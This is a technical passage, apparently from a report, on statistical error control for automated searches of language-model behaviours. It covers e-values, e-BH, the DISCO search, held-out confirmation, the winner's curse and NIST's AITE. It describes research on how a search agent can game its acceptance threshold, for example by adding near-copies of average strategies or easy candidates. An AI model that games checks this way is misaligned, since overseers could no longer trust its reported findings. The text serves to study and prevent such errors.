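A smaller κ gives smaller e-values for ordinary results and larger ones for extreme results. The conversion loses much of the evidence for any κ. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of about 0.0006.

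A bet designed for the question can do better. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, use one for success counts. If X of n tries succeed and the baseline rate is θ, then

E = exp[X − n ln(1 + θ(e − 1))],

where e is the usual constant, 2.718. In the novel-summary example, 8 long summaries out of 20 against a baseline of 20% give an e-value of 8.1, whereas converting the p-value of 0.032 gives only 2.8. This bet does best when the true rate is about 40%. If only 4 of the 20 summaries are long, the gambler is left with 15 cents.

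The gambler can also bet the winnings from one batch on the next. If a second batch gives another 8 long summaries out of 20, the running product is 8.1 × 8.1, or about 66. The product remains a valid e-value whenever the tester stops, provided that each new e-value averages at most 1 given everything that came before. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. P-values can't be multiplied like this, because five unremarkable p-values of 0.5 have a product of about 0.03.

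Artola Velasco and colleagues apply the running product to drug approval, where the developer decides after each trial whether to pay for another. The developer profits from approval and will time the trials to get it, but the regulator's risk of approving a drug that is worse than the baseline stays within its limit. A searcher that keeps testing its favourite candidate is in much the same position as the developer.

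### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted Benjamini-Hochberg to e-values. Their procedure, e-BH, ranks the e-values from largest to smallest and accepts the top k candidates, where k is the largest rank at which the e-value is at least K/(kα). K is the maximum number of candidates the search can include, and the tester fixes it before the search starts.

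Suppose α is 0.1 and the tester has reserved 20 slots. The limit at rank k is 200/k. With κ = 0.5, a candidate with a p-value of 0.0001 has an e-value of 50, so the tester needs four such candidates before accepting any. With 8 slots, the limit is 80/k and two are enough. With 20 candidates, Benjamini-Hochberg would accept one with that p-value even if it were the only one, because its limit at rank 1 is 0.005.

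In return for this strictness, the guarantee holds however the candidates overlap. If the tester accepts R candidates, each of them has an e-value of at least K/(αR). Each accepted candidate that is not real adds 1/R to the false share, which is therefore no more than αE/K. Summing over all the candidates that are not real gives

false share ≤ (α/K) × (sum of their e-values).

There are at most K true nulls, and each of their e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most α. This holds however the e-values depend on one another, so e-BH doesn't need a correction like Benjamini-Yekutieli.

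The drawback of e-BH is lower power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the procedure's FDR often ends up far below its target, which means it misses real effects that it could have reported without exceeding the target. Wang and Ramdas themselves say that e-BH will typically be no more powerful than Benjamini-Hochberg if the only e-values available are converted p-values. A tester with a finished list and separate queries for each candidate has little reason to switch to e-BH.

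*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that a candidate's running product can be valid when the tester decides when to stop using only that candidate's data, yet fail when other candidates' data influence the decision. Suppose a searcher tests "hedges on medical questions" on a batch of responses today and will use the same batch tomorrow to test "hedges on questions about doses". The searcher has already seen the responses, so it knows roughly how tomorrow's bet will turn out and can stop before a loss. Wang and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if each new response depends on the past only through the query. Fresh queries to an unchanging model meet this condition, but a provider that updates the model halfway through the search could break it.

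### Why the count has to be reserved

A searcher rarely knows in advance how many candidates it will test, so it must reserve as many slots as the budget could cover. If it reserves 30 and tests 10, every e-value must be three times as large as with 10 slots.

The proof fails if K is the observed count, because it divides each e-value by K and takes the average, which works only if K is a fixed number. If a large e-value makes the searcher stop early, the largest e-values are divided by the smallest counts, and the average of E/K rises. Stopping at the first acceptance can also inflate the FDR here, to 31% within 20 candidates if each false candidate's e-value is either just large enough for acceptance at the current count or zero.

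Madras and colleagues consider what happens if the searcher reserves fewer slots than the search needs. Keeping only the candidates with the largest e-values would bring back selection bias. Keeping a random subset would be valid, but would discard candidates the searcher had already used queries on. The searcher could also stop when the slots are full, leaving the rest of the budget unused.

The researchers first tried adding e-BH to the five uncorrected search methods whose findings they retested. Each method used half of its queries to search and the other half to run fresh tests of its findings. The researchers converted the results of these tests into e-values and applied e-BH at α = 0.1. True discoveries (findings that passed the later retest) fell by 36% on average. Some of that loss must come from searching with half the queries. The researchers were already using a boosted version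 of e-BH, which multiplies each e-value by a factor of 1 or more when the tester knows the e-value's distribution under the null hypothesis.

### How DISCO uses the observed count

To recover some of the lost power, Madras and colleagues designed DISCO, a search that may use the observed count because it restricts what the searcher can see. In each round:

1. The searcher picks an earlier candidate or proposes a new one.
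2. A separate model call writes a batch of queries for it. Before a candidate's first batch, another agent fixes the statistical test, which stays the same in later rounds.
3. The program runs the queries, converts the p-value and multiplies it into the candidate's running product.
4. The program freezes the candidate if its product has reached a ceiling or it has had its maximum number of rounds.

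When the budget runs out, e-BH selects which candidates to accept, with K set to the number tested. The main experiments used a ceiling of 50 and a maximum of three rounds. The program also dropped any candidate whose product fell below 0.99.

The searcher sees only whether each product is in the bottom bin (below 0.99), the middle bin or the top bin (50 or more). It never sees the target model's responses or the exact products, so it can't tell a candidate at 1.2 from one at 45. The results can therefore influence how many candidates the searcher tests only through the bins. Once the bins are known, this number carries no further information about a false candidate's exact product, so the proof can average the two separately.

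A false candidate that reaches the ceiling needs separate treatment, since the searcher can see that it did very well. The bound therefore has two parts:

FDR ≤ α × A + K × H.

Here A is the average final product of a false candidate that stays below the ceiling, H is the chance that a false candidate reaches the ceiling, and K is the largest number of candidates the budget allows. The second part assumes the worst case, in which every candidate on the list is false whenever a false candidate reaches the ceiling.

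With α = 0.05, 30 possible candidates and up to three rounds each, a ceiling of 200 and κ = 0.5 give a bound of 0.05 × 1.00 + 30 × 0.00006, or about 0.052. Lowering the ceiling to 50 and κ to 0.2 raises the bound to 0.05 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.0026, or about 0.12. Both examples use two bins, above and below the ceiling. In an example with a third bin, A rises to 5.3 and the bound to 0.28, because a searcher that sees finer bins learns more about the products.

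Madras and colleagues therefore used a second bound in their experiments, which they calculate after the run from the bins where the candidates finished. It limits the FDR to 10% if no false candidate reached the ceiling. The estimated chance of a false candidate reaching the ceiling averaged at most 4.1% on text tasks and 2.3% on image tasks. Even if every run where this happened produced an entirely false list, the overall FDR limit would be about 14% for text and 12% for images.

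Besides the freezing rules and the bins, the proof requires that responses depend on the past only through the query and that p-values for false candidates follow a known distribution. A null hypothesis that covers a range can break the last condition. For example, if the null hypothesis is "at most 20% of summaries are long" and the true rate is 5%, large p-values will be more common than the calculation assumes. Madras and colleagues prove a cruder bound for such cases, α + K/ceiling, but with 30 candidates, a ceiling of 50 and α = 0.1, the bound is 70%, which is too high to be useful.

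### How the corrected methods compare

The researchers compared DISCO with two other searches that choose a candidate each round. One uses e-BH with reserved slots and lets the searcher see exact results. The other accepts any candidate whose running product reaches 10, which limits each false candidate's chance of acceptance to 10% but doesn't limit the FDR. The table shows true discoveries per run and the Storey estimate of the FDR, against a target of 0.10.

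| Method | True discoveries, text | FDR, text | True discoveries, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report + e-BH | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.4 | 0.19 |
| Uniform probing + e-BH | 0.3 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| Repeated-sample probing + e-BH | 1.5 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive red teaming + e-BH | 2.6 | 0.00 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| Investigator agent + e-BH | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| Reserved-slot search | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
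| DISCO | 7.1 | 0.00 | 6.9 | 0.01 |
| Per-candidate control | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.01 |

Adding e-BH brought the FDR on text tasks close to zero. It worked less well on images, especially handedness, where the estimate was 0.29 for self-report and about 0.2 for adaptive red teaming and repeated-sample probing. Madras and colleagues suspect that these methods' prompts allowed claims too vague to test properly. The e-BH guarantee covers only the queries in the first test, and a verifier that interprets a vague claim differently will write different queries.

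DISCO's measured FDR was far below its target. About 4% of its text findings and 2% of its image findings failed the retest at the 0.05 cutoff, and the Storey estimates are lower still. One reason is that the general inequality for e-values is loose: it allows a false candidate a 2% chance of ever reaching an e-value of 50, but with κ = 0.2 the chance of doing so within three rounds is only 0.26%. A more lenient target would probably not have helped much. When the researchers reapplied the final step to the text runs at a target of 2.5%, DISCO still made 6.6 true discoveries per run, compared with 7.1 at 10%, evidently because most candidates had either ample evidence or very little.

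Per-candidate control and DISCO both averaged 7.0 true discoveries over the seven combinations of task and searcher, with similarly low FDRs. But with per-candidate control, as with any fixed significance level, the share of discoveries that are false depends on how many of the candidates are real. In a simulation where real behaviours were sparse, its FDR exceeded the target at every level tested, from 1% to 20%, while DISCO and the reserved-slot search stayed within it. Per-candidate control is a reasonable shortcut when the searcher's guesses are usually right, but it is poorly suited to searches for rare or surprising behaviours.

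The DISCO figures average two settings, and hiding the results did not make the search worse. On text tasks, DISCO made 8.9 true discoveries per run with three bins and 5.3 with exact products and summaries of the responses, which require a different form of the bound. Most of the gap came from the hedging task (16.6 versus 6.8), and the two settings were nearly equal on images.

The counts of true discoveries treat overlapping findings as separate. On the handedness task, DISCO averaged 13.2 true discoveries in at most 20 rounds, so nearly every candidate it tried must have passed almost at once. Several of those findings could be versions of one fact, that the image model draws right-handed people. On the mirror task, where a batch size of 50 queries left only eight rounds, DISCO averaged about one true discovery, while the uncorrected investigator agent averaged 2.3.

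### Many tests of one hypothesis

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the running product of e-values to test one broad hypothesis in several ways. In its system, POPPER, one language model derives implications of the hypothesis, and a second tests each implication on existing data. POPPER accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α.

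One example is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The first test, of physical interactions between proteins, had a p-value of 1 and halved the gambler's dollar. The second, of correlated gene activity across tissues, had a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. The third test gave no p-value. The fourth, on rare mutations, had a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the published total to 30.78, well above the 10 needed at α = 0.1. That total is consistent with treating the missing p-value as 1, which is the cautious choice.

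The method requires every implication to be relevant, meaning that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of each smaller test must also be true. Suppose a searcher wants to show that a model is more overconfident in French, and tests whether its French answers are longer. They may well be longer for unrelated reasons, and the large e-value from that test would then support a false claim.

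POPPER therefore has another language model check relevance. Huang and colleagues scrambled the columns of their data so that there was nothing to find, then measured how often the system still accepted a hypothesis. With a target rate of 10%, the system accepted one in 8% to 10% of cases on three datasets. Without the relevance check, the rate was 13% to 34%. Combining p-values by Fisher's method, which assumes independent tests and no early stopping, gave a rate of 17% to 31%.

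The choice of model mattered even more. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 3.5. With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, the error rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses was 78%. The most common cause of failure in POPPER's workflow was a misread p-value. The relevance checker also rated slightly more of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis than human raters did (85% compared with 77%).

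POPPER controls the error rate for one hypothesis at a time, not across a list. Huang and colleagues leave FDR control to future work, but the final product for each hypothesis is an e-value, so a tester could pass these e-values to e-BH with one slot reserved for each hypothesis.

### Spending an error budget over time

Online methods decide whether to count each candidate as a discovery as it arrives, without knowing how many will follow. In alpha-investing, the tester starts with an error allowance, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. LORD++ and SAFFRON are later rules of the same family. A searcher can go on testing while discoveries keep coming, but without them has to use ever stricter significance levels or stop.

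*An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024) uses e-values to control the false discovery rate as the search adds candidates. The tester gives each candidate a weight in advance, and the weights sum to at most 1. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, at α = 0.1 the first candidate needs an e-value of 20 to pass on its own and the fifth needs 320. With equal weights for 20 candidates, each would need 200. Decreasing weights help if the searcher's best ideas come first.

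Madras and colleagues see little benefit in online methods for behaviour searches, because a search with a fixed budget can test only a limited number of candidates and nobody needs a decision before the search ends. Their reserved-slot search is the equal-weight version of online e-BH. Online control would make more sense for a public registry of model behaviours that accepted entries year after year.

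### When the searcher can move the threshold

A searcher can make a doubtful candidate easier to accept by adding easy ones. With 20 slots and α = 0.1, a candidate needs an e-value of 200 to pass e-BH on its own. If the searcher also submits 15 skills that the target model obviously has, the doubtful candidate needs only 200/16, or 12.5. The FDR guarantee still holds, but the one finding that readers care about only had to meet a much lower threshold. Benjamini-Hochberg has the same weakness, and so does alpha-investing, where easy discoveries increase the error budget for riskier tests.

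The easy candidates in that example at least have to be real. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, studied a rule that a searcher can loosen with mediocre candidates. Language models proposed stock-trading strategies and scored each one on past prices by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. The search accepted a strategy only if its score exceeded the best score that luck alone would be expected to produce:

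threshold = (standard deviation of the scores so far) × (a factor that grows with the number of strategies tried).

The second factor grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N) for N strategies. Adding a strategy with an average score reduces the standard deviation by a fraction of about 1/(2N) but raises the second factor by a fraction of only about 1/(2N ln N). At N = 100, these changes are about 0.5% and 0.1%, so each extra average strategy lowers the threshold. A searcher could add near-copies of an average strategy to the record until the strategy they favoured passed.

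Gençay tested this by inserting 30 near-copies into 12 recorded searches. The threshold, measured as an annual Sharpe ratio, fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum standard deviation in advance reduced the fall to 0.05, and a rule against lowering the threshold prevented it. After the insertion, four of the 12 searches accepted a new best strategy under the original rule, and one did under each of the stricter rules.

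The evidence that the models exploited the rule on their own is weak. The share of GPT-4.1's strategies that were near-copies of earlier ones was 69% when it could see the threshold, 65% when it saw only the raw scores, and 64% when the threshold could not fall. Each condition had only three runs.

Gençay argues against correcting for near-copies during the search by counting only the effectively independent strategies, even though about 100 strategies amounted to only six to eight independent ones. More near-copies would reduce the effective count as well as the standard deviation, so the threshold would fall even faster. It is safer to use the full count while the search runs and report the effective count afterwards.

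With the rule, 36 of 37 searches reported no acceptable strategy, whereas all 16 searches without it reported one. None of the selected strategies, including the one the rule accepted, had a return clearly different from zero on later data. The rule also gave an early sign that a search was unlikely to succeed. Searches that stopped once the threshold had stayed at or above the best score for three strategies in a row ended after eight or nine strategies instead of about 100. However, Gençay included no strategy known to work, so the experiment can't measure how often the rule would reject a good one.

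## Confirming candidates on data the search has not seen

DISCO protects its error rate by hiding most results from the searcher. A tester can instead let the searcher see all the results, treat its findings as candidates, and test them on new data. This approach, called held-out confirmation, needs simpler mathematics than e-values do, but it works only if the new data played no part in the search.

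### Freezing the claim

The design has two stages, a free search and then a strict test:

1. The searcher explores the target model in any way it likes and hands over a list of candidates.
2. The tester freezes each candidate by recording the claim, the new prompts or their source, the scoring rule, the baseline and the number of trials.
3. The tester runs the target model on the new prompts and calculates one p-value for each candidate.
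4. The tester corrects for the number of candidates in step 3 and reports every result, including the failures.

Suppose a search suggests that a model is overconfident in French. The frozen claim might be that the model's answers to 200 medical questions from a named exam contain a phrase from a fixed list of hedges less often in French than in English. If the claim fails, the tester can't add a phrase to the list or switch to legal questions and then report a confirmation. Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis (2009), in *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, call this "moving the goalposts" and say it helped false candidate-gene findings persist. The 2007 replication criteria ruled it out.

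The test needs new prompts, because fresh responses to the old ones can repeat a result that depended on which prompts the searcher happened to try. If a target model solves nine of the ten riddles that a searcher wrote, those riddles may have been easy or close to ones in the training data. The model will then probably solve nine of them again. This would only be evidence about those ten riddles, so testing whether the model can solve riddles in general requires ones that the searcher never tried.

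It also helps to have a different person or model write the new prompts, while keeping the claim and the scoring rule fixed. Kraft and colleagues point out that small differences from the original study make a replication more credible, because a flaw peculiar to the first study is less likely to recur in the second.

A second test removes most of the findings that passed by chance. In the earlier example, a search of 1,000 candidates passed 40 real ones and 47.5 false ones on average. If the tester retests them on new prompts with the same level (0.05) and power (0.8), 32 real ones and about 2.4 false ones pass again, so the false share drops from 54% to 7%. But if a looser search had passed 500 false candidates, about 25 of them would pass the retest, so the tester still has to correct for multiple comparisons among the retested candidates. Candidates dropped during the search don't count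 toward this correction, because they weren't tested on the new prompts. This would solve the counting problem in the search that Lu and colleagues ran.

Geneticists worked in two stages for a different reason, which Kraft and colleagues explain was to save money. They read the whole genome in some participants and only the most promising variants in the rest. With unlimited funds, testing every variant in everyone would have given more statistical power. A searcher doesn't have that option because it writes its candidates after reading the responses, whereas the geneticists' list of variants existed before their data.

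### The winner's curse

Even a real candidate will usually do worse in the second stage, because the searcher picked it for its high score and high scores are partly luck. Suppose a searcher gives the target model 20 trials at each of 100 tasks, and the true pass rate is 50% on every task. The model's highest score on any task will be about 77% on average. On new trials of that task, it will score about 50%.

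Geneticists call this the winner's curse. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* distinguishes ranking bias, which comes from picking the top of a long list, from selection bias, which comes from reporting only results that pass a threshold. A capability search that lists its most striking findings can have both biases. *The projack* gives the example of a psoriasis study in which researchers tested 480,000 variants in 1,350 patients and 1,400 controls, then checked ten of the most significant in 5,000 patients and 5,000 controls. All ten odds ratios were closer to 1 in the larger sample.

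Palmer and Pe’er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability*, measured the effect across a field. Of the 332 papers they found on traits that vary along a scale, only 100 gave enough information to analyse. The researchers in those 100 papers had tried to replicate 1,652 associations. If the first estimates had been accurate, about 1,498 associations should have reached p < 0.05 in the second sample, but only 793 did. After shrinking the first estimates to allow for the winner's curse, Palmer and Pe’er predicted that 888 would.

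Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, report that the winner's curse often can't by itself explain why associations fail to replicate. They traced the remaining gap between predicted and actual replications to two other causes. Some papers tried to replicate the association in people of different ancestry, and many overstated the number of people in the replication test of each variant. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the prediction corrected for the winner's curse was 458 replications out of 707, and the actual number was 457. This close match covers only a small and unusually well-documented part of the literature.

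The success rates in a search report should therefore come from the confirmation data alone, because pooling both stages would keep part of the bias. In the example of 100 tasks, 77% on the first 20 trials and 50% on the next 20 would average to about 64%, which is still 14 points above the true rate.

### What confirmation costs

The number of trials depends on the gap between the true rate and the baseline, and on how strict the test is. If p₀ is the baseline and p₁ is the true rate, the normal approximation for a one-sided test gives

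n ≈ [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The z values from the normal distribution are 1.64 for a level of 0.05 and 0.84 for a power of 0.8. For a true rate of 20% and a baseline of 10%, the numerator is 1.64 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4 = 0.83. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 69 trials.

| True rate (baseline 10%) | Trials at level 0.05 | At 0.0005 | At 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
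| 15% | 250 | 660 | 1,440 |
| 20% | 69 | 175 | 375 |
| 30% | 20 | 50 | 100 |

The middle level is the Bonferroni limit for 100 candidates (0.05/100), and the last is the genome-wide threshold. The approximation somewhat underestimates the number of trials needed at strict levels, and an exact calculation raises 375 to roughly 450. Still, as with sample sizes in genetics, moving from the first level to the last requires only five to seven times as many trials. Halving the gap between the true rate and the baseline increases the number of trials by nearly as much.

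The table also shows why the winner's curse matters for planning. Suppose a behaviour occurred in 30% of trials during the search, but its true rate is 20%. A tester who trusts the 30% will plan 20 trials and require at least five successes to pass. A behaviour with a true rate of 20% reaches five only 37% of the time. When it passes, its observed rate averages 29%, which seems to confirm the inflated estimate. Reporting failed confirmations as well as passes at least lets readers see this selection.

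Strict confirmation costs little when the responses are short texts. In an automated search described in the next part of this section, testing one candidate took 120 to 400 judgements. Proposing and judging it cost about nine cents, excluding the cost of running the target models.

Confirming candidates can be expensive when the trials are long agent tasks. If a single attempt costs $20, confirming 100 candidates with 175 trials each costs $350,000. The trials must also be independent, so the tester needs 175 different tasks for each candidate, and building them may be harder than paying for the attempts. The tester can save the most by confirming fewer candidates. With ten candidates, the Bonferroni level is 0.005, each candidate needs about 123 trials, and the total cost falls to about $25,000.

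### An automated search with a confirmation stage

Developers often modify a finished model, for example by training it further, and want to know what else changed. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) built a search for such side effects that confirms candidates on held-out data.

The program sorts a large collection of prompts into groups by topic and collects responses from the original and the modified model. It then splits the prompts in each group into two sets, keeping all responses to a prompt in the same set. GPT-5 reads 20 responses by each model from one set and describes how the two models' responses differ. A cheaper judge model, Qwen3-Next-80B, reads the description and one response from the other set, without being told which model wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well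 the response fits the original model.

Pope and colleagues score each description by its AUC, the probability that a random response from the original model gets a higher rating than a random response from the modified one. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect separation. They compute a p-value from the ratings with a rank test, then select descriptions within each prompt collection using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate of 5%.

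If the two models behave identically on a group of prompts, a blinded judge's ratings can't depend on which model wrote a response, so even a careless judge gives a description no extra chance of passing. A poor judge mainly reduces the test's power to detect real differences. When Pope and colleagues repeated the work with two other judges, the number of descriptions that passed for a subtly modified model fell from ten to one or two. For a heavily modified model, each of the three judges passed between 134 and 160.

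In the first experiment, Pope and colleagues planted differences by instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as one of 36 personas, such as a music lover or a moral nihilist. They then searched with prompts about the other 35. On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed. The description named the planted persona in 65% of the prompt groups, and at least one description did so in every run. The rate was only 10% for the persona opposed to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model tended not to adopt that persona.

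So the method has good power when the difference is large. But about a third of the descriptions passed without naming the planted persona. Pope and colleagues say these usually described related, less specific traits. A tester who didn't know the planted persona would have had to work out which descriptions came closest.

They then studied three real modifications. One trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Another edited ten facts directly in the weights of Llama 3 8B. The last trained Llama 2 7B further to make it forget Harry Potter, a procedure called unlearning. The prompts came from Persona (statements about values and personality), BOLD (unfinished sentences from Wikipedia) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

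| Modification | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model best shows why open-ended search is useful. A fixed benchmark that reads only the model's "yes" or "no" to each Persona statement showed an average change of about 1.5 percentage points. The search found that the edited model kept drifting into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. This drift was plausibly a side effect of one of the ten edits, which had made Tirana, the Albanian capital, the answer to a question.

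It is also encouraging that no description passed for unlearning, since the uncorrected searches that Madras and colleagues retested seemed to fill their lists whatever they found. However, this test could detect only fairly large differences. With 400 judgements for each of 135 descriptions, a description needs an AUC of about 0.60 to pass if no others do. The ten that passed on BOLD averaged 0.59, and the test could easily have missed one or two differences of that size on the Persona prompts. Comparing a model with an exact copy of itself would be a cleaner negative control, because any description that passed would be false.

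### What a validated description does not prove

When a description passes, that is good evidence that the two models differ on those prompts and that the description helps the judge tell them apart. Pope and colleagues note that passing doesn't show that every clause is accurate. For example, one description says that the edited model recasts entertainers as political figures, often with Soviet or Albanian connections, but the judge could separate the models by looking only for the word "Albania".

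The judge might tell the models apart without using the description. If it tends to attribute the more coherent response to the original model, it can separate two models that differ in coherence even when the description is about something else. A tester could check for this by giving the judge descriptions from an unrelated comparison and counting how many pass.

Passing also doesn't show that an effect is large or general. An AUC of 0.59 means that the judge would rank a random pair of responses correctly only 59% of the time. For the edited model on BOLD, the average AUC was 0.71 on the topic that had suggested the description and 0.61 on other topics, so part of what the search found was specific to that topic.

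After confirmation, GPT-5 condenses the surviving descriptions into a few themes, such as the edited model's greater willingness to justify deception. These themes are the part most people will read, but Pope and colleagues leave validating them to future work. Until it is validated, a theme is closer to a new candidate than to a confirmed finding.

### How reuse spoils a held-out set

Held-out prompts no longer count as unseen once the searcher learns something from them. Suppose a tester holds back 400 prompts, and the target model succeeds on half of them. A searcher proposes 100 unrelated rules for predicting which prompts the model will get right, such as "those with an even number of words". All of the rules are worthless, but by luck about half score slightly above 50% on the held-out prompts. The searcher sees the scores and reverses the rules that scored below 50%, which raises the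 average score to about 52%. It then submits a final rule that takes a majority vote of the other 100.

The vote will be right on about 65% of the held-out prompts, with a p-value of roughly one in a billion, but it will be right on only half of new prompts. Neither a Bonferroni correction for 101 tests nor the genome-wide threshold helps, because both assume that the tester could have listed the tests before seeing the data. Here, the searcher built its last rule from the results of the earlier tests.

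The safest remedy is to use new prompts for every round. For cases where prompts are scarce, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes ways to limit what the searcher learns from the held-out data. One method, Thresholdout, gives the searcher access to that data only through a program. The searcher submits something to check, such as the accuracy of a rule, and the program compares its average on the searcher's own data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program confirms only that they agree. If they are far apart, it returns a corrected estimate with random noise added.

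This defeats the voting trick. Each worthless rule scores close to 50% on both sets, so the program reports a hundred times that the scores agree, and the searcher never learns which rules to reverse. The searcher could still build a vote from the scores on its own data, but that vote would score about 65% there and 50% on the held-out prompts, and the program would reveal the gap.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a set of methods that limit how much any one data point can affect a program's replies. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the searcher overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. Each time the searcher overfits, it uses up some of the allowance. The proof gives only growth rates, so a tester with 400 prompts can't use it to work out how many questions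 are safe.

Dwork and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, which a tester can apply by hand. After k pass-or-fail answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories of answers, and each leads to one next candidate. Correcting for all 2ᵏ candidates therefore covers whichever one the searcher proposes. After ten answers there are 1,024 possible histories, so the tester can check the eleventh candidate on the same prompts at a significance level of 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. In the earlier example of a 20% rate and a 10% baseline, this raises the number of trials needed from 69 to about 230. Reporting exact scores instead of pass or fail would create far more possible histories. DISCO's bins limit the searcher's information for a similar reason.

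### When each finding steers the next

A false finding does more damage if the search builds on it. The search by Lu and colleagues starts each new proposal from a task in its archive, and some automated research systems repeatedly modify their best model so far. *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) studies the second case, in which a program repeatedly varies its current model to produce a challenger and replaces the current model if the challenger seems better.

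Before allowing a replacement, Guo's method freezes the challenger and collects new evidence in every test setting that the researcher has named in advance. It calculates an e-value for each setting and keeps the smallest, so a challenger has to do better in all of them. The e-value needed for acceptance generally rises as the search tests more challengers and falls after each acceptance, as in the online methods. If anyone changes the challenger after seeing its evidence, the changed version counts as a new candidate and needs new evidence.

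Guo's simulation shows why it matters to freeze a challenger before collecting the evidence used to judge it. The simulated challengers all fell just short of a worthwhile improvement, so every acceptance was a mistake. When the program froze one challenger in advance, the e-value reached 20 in 0.052% of 100,000 trials. When it collected evidence on 64 versions, picked the best and counted the evidence used to pick it, the rate rose to 3.802%. When it picked the best version and then started again with new evidence, the rate was 0.063%.

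The increase is about what 64 separate chances of 0.06% would produce, so it comes from the 63 uncounted comparisons. The final rate looks modest only because Guo's test was very conservative.

Guo also simulated whole searches. When no challenger was better and the program didn't correct for the number tested, it accepted at least one of the first 500 challengers in 99.9% of runs. In a different simulation, some changes improved scores in the development setting but reduced them in a second setting. A program that corrected for the number of tests but used only scores from the development setting had a false discovery rate of 62%. The full gate made no false acceptances in 5,000 runs.

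However, the gate's two main versions accepted only 20% and 25% of real improvements. A rule that compared average scores in both settings accepted 87%, with a false discovery rate of 3.4%, but it does not guarantee that the rate would stay that low elsewhere. All of Guo's experiments used simulations or small classifiers, so it is still unclear how the gate would perform in a search run by language-model agents.

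### Keeping the test data out of reach

Held-out prompts can also stop being new if they end up in the target model's training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) to prevent this. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, outside organisations contribute unpublished datasets with a task for each, developers submit models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment. NIST handles both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material, according to its *FAQs*.

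The programme is at an early stage. NIST's July road map (2026) lists three tests and results from a single model at launch, and NIST eventually aims to have hundreds of tests. The three tests cover controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), with 641 trials; checking variants in human genomes, with 10,000 trials; and recognising public safety events in images, with 3,000 trials. NIST plans to publish scores with measures of uncertainty. On the quantum dot test, for instance, its *AITE Test Results* gives the example model a mean squared error of 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.30.

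Keeping the test data secret prevents teams from training on it, but each published score still reveals a little about it. An earlier evaluation plan, NIST's *GenAI Test Code Pilot Evaluation Plan*, allowed each team one submission every 24 hours. This limit slows the release of information but doesn't stop it. If submissions stayed open long enough, a team could collect the hundred scores in the voting example in just over three months.

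NIST's tests also begin with a task that someone has chosen, so they can't replace an open-ended search. They could serve as its second stage if a data provider built a private dataset to test a frozen candidate. The result would still apply mainly to that dataset, since NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

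## Errors that survive correction and retesting

Corrections for multiple tests and confirmation on held-out data protect only against chance errors. Chance errors vary in direction from sample to sample, so they average out as data accumulate, but a systematic error pushes every sample the same way. If a kitchen scale reads 50 grams too high, weighing a bag of flour a thousand times gives a precise wrong answer, and weighing it again tomorrow gives the same one. A larger sample also makes a biased result look more certain. With no true effect, a bias of size b, and n responses whose standard deviation is σ, the test statistic averages b√n/σ, which grows without limit as n increases.

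### False associations from ancestry

Geneticists call this problem population stratification. A sample includes several ancestry groups, which differ in how common both a genetic variant and a disease are. The variant then correlates with the disease without affecting it.

For example, a harmless variant might have a frequency of 60% in one group and 40% in another. If 60% of the patients but only 50% of the controls come from the first group, the variant's frequency is 52% in patients and 50% in controls. With 2,000 patients and 2,000 controls, a typical p-value is about 0.08. With 20,000 of each it is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which passes the genome-wide threshold. A second study that recruits people in the same way will find the same association between the variant and the disease, in the same direction.

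Geneticists have three main defences. Genomic control uses the variants with no effect as a gauge. Most variants don't influence a given trait, so the median of their chi-squared statistics should be about 0.455, the value that chance produces. The researcher calculates

λ = observed median / 0.455

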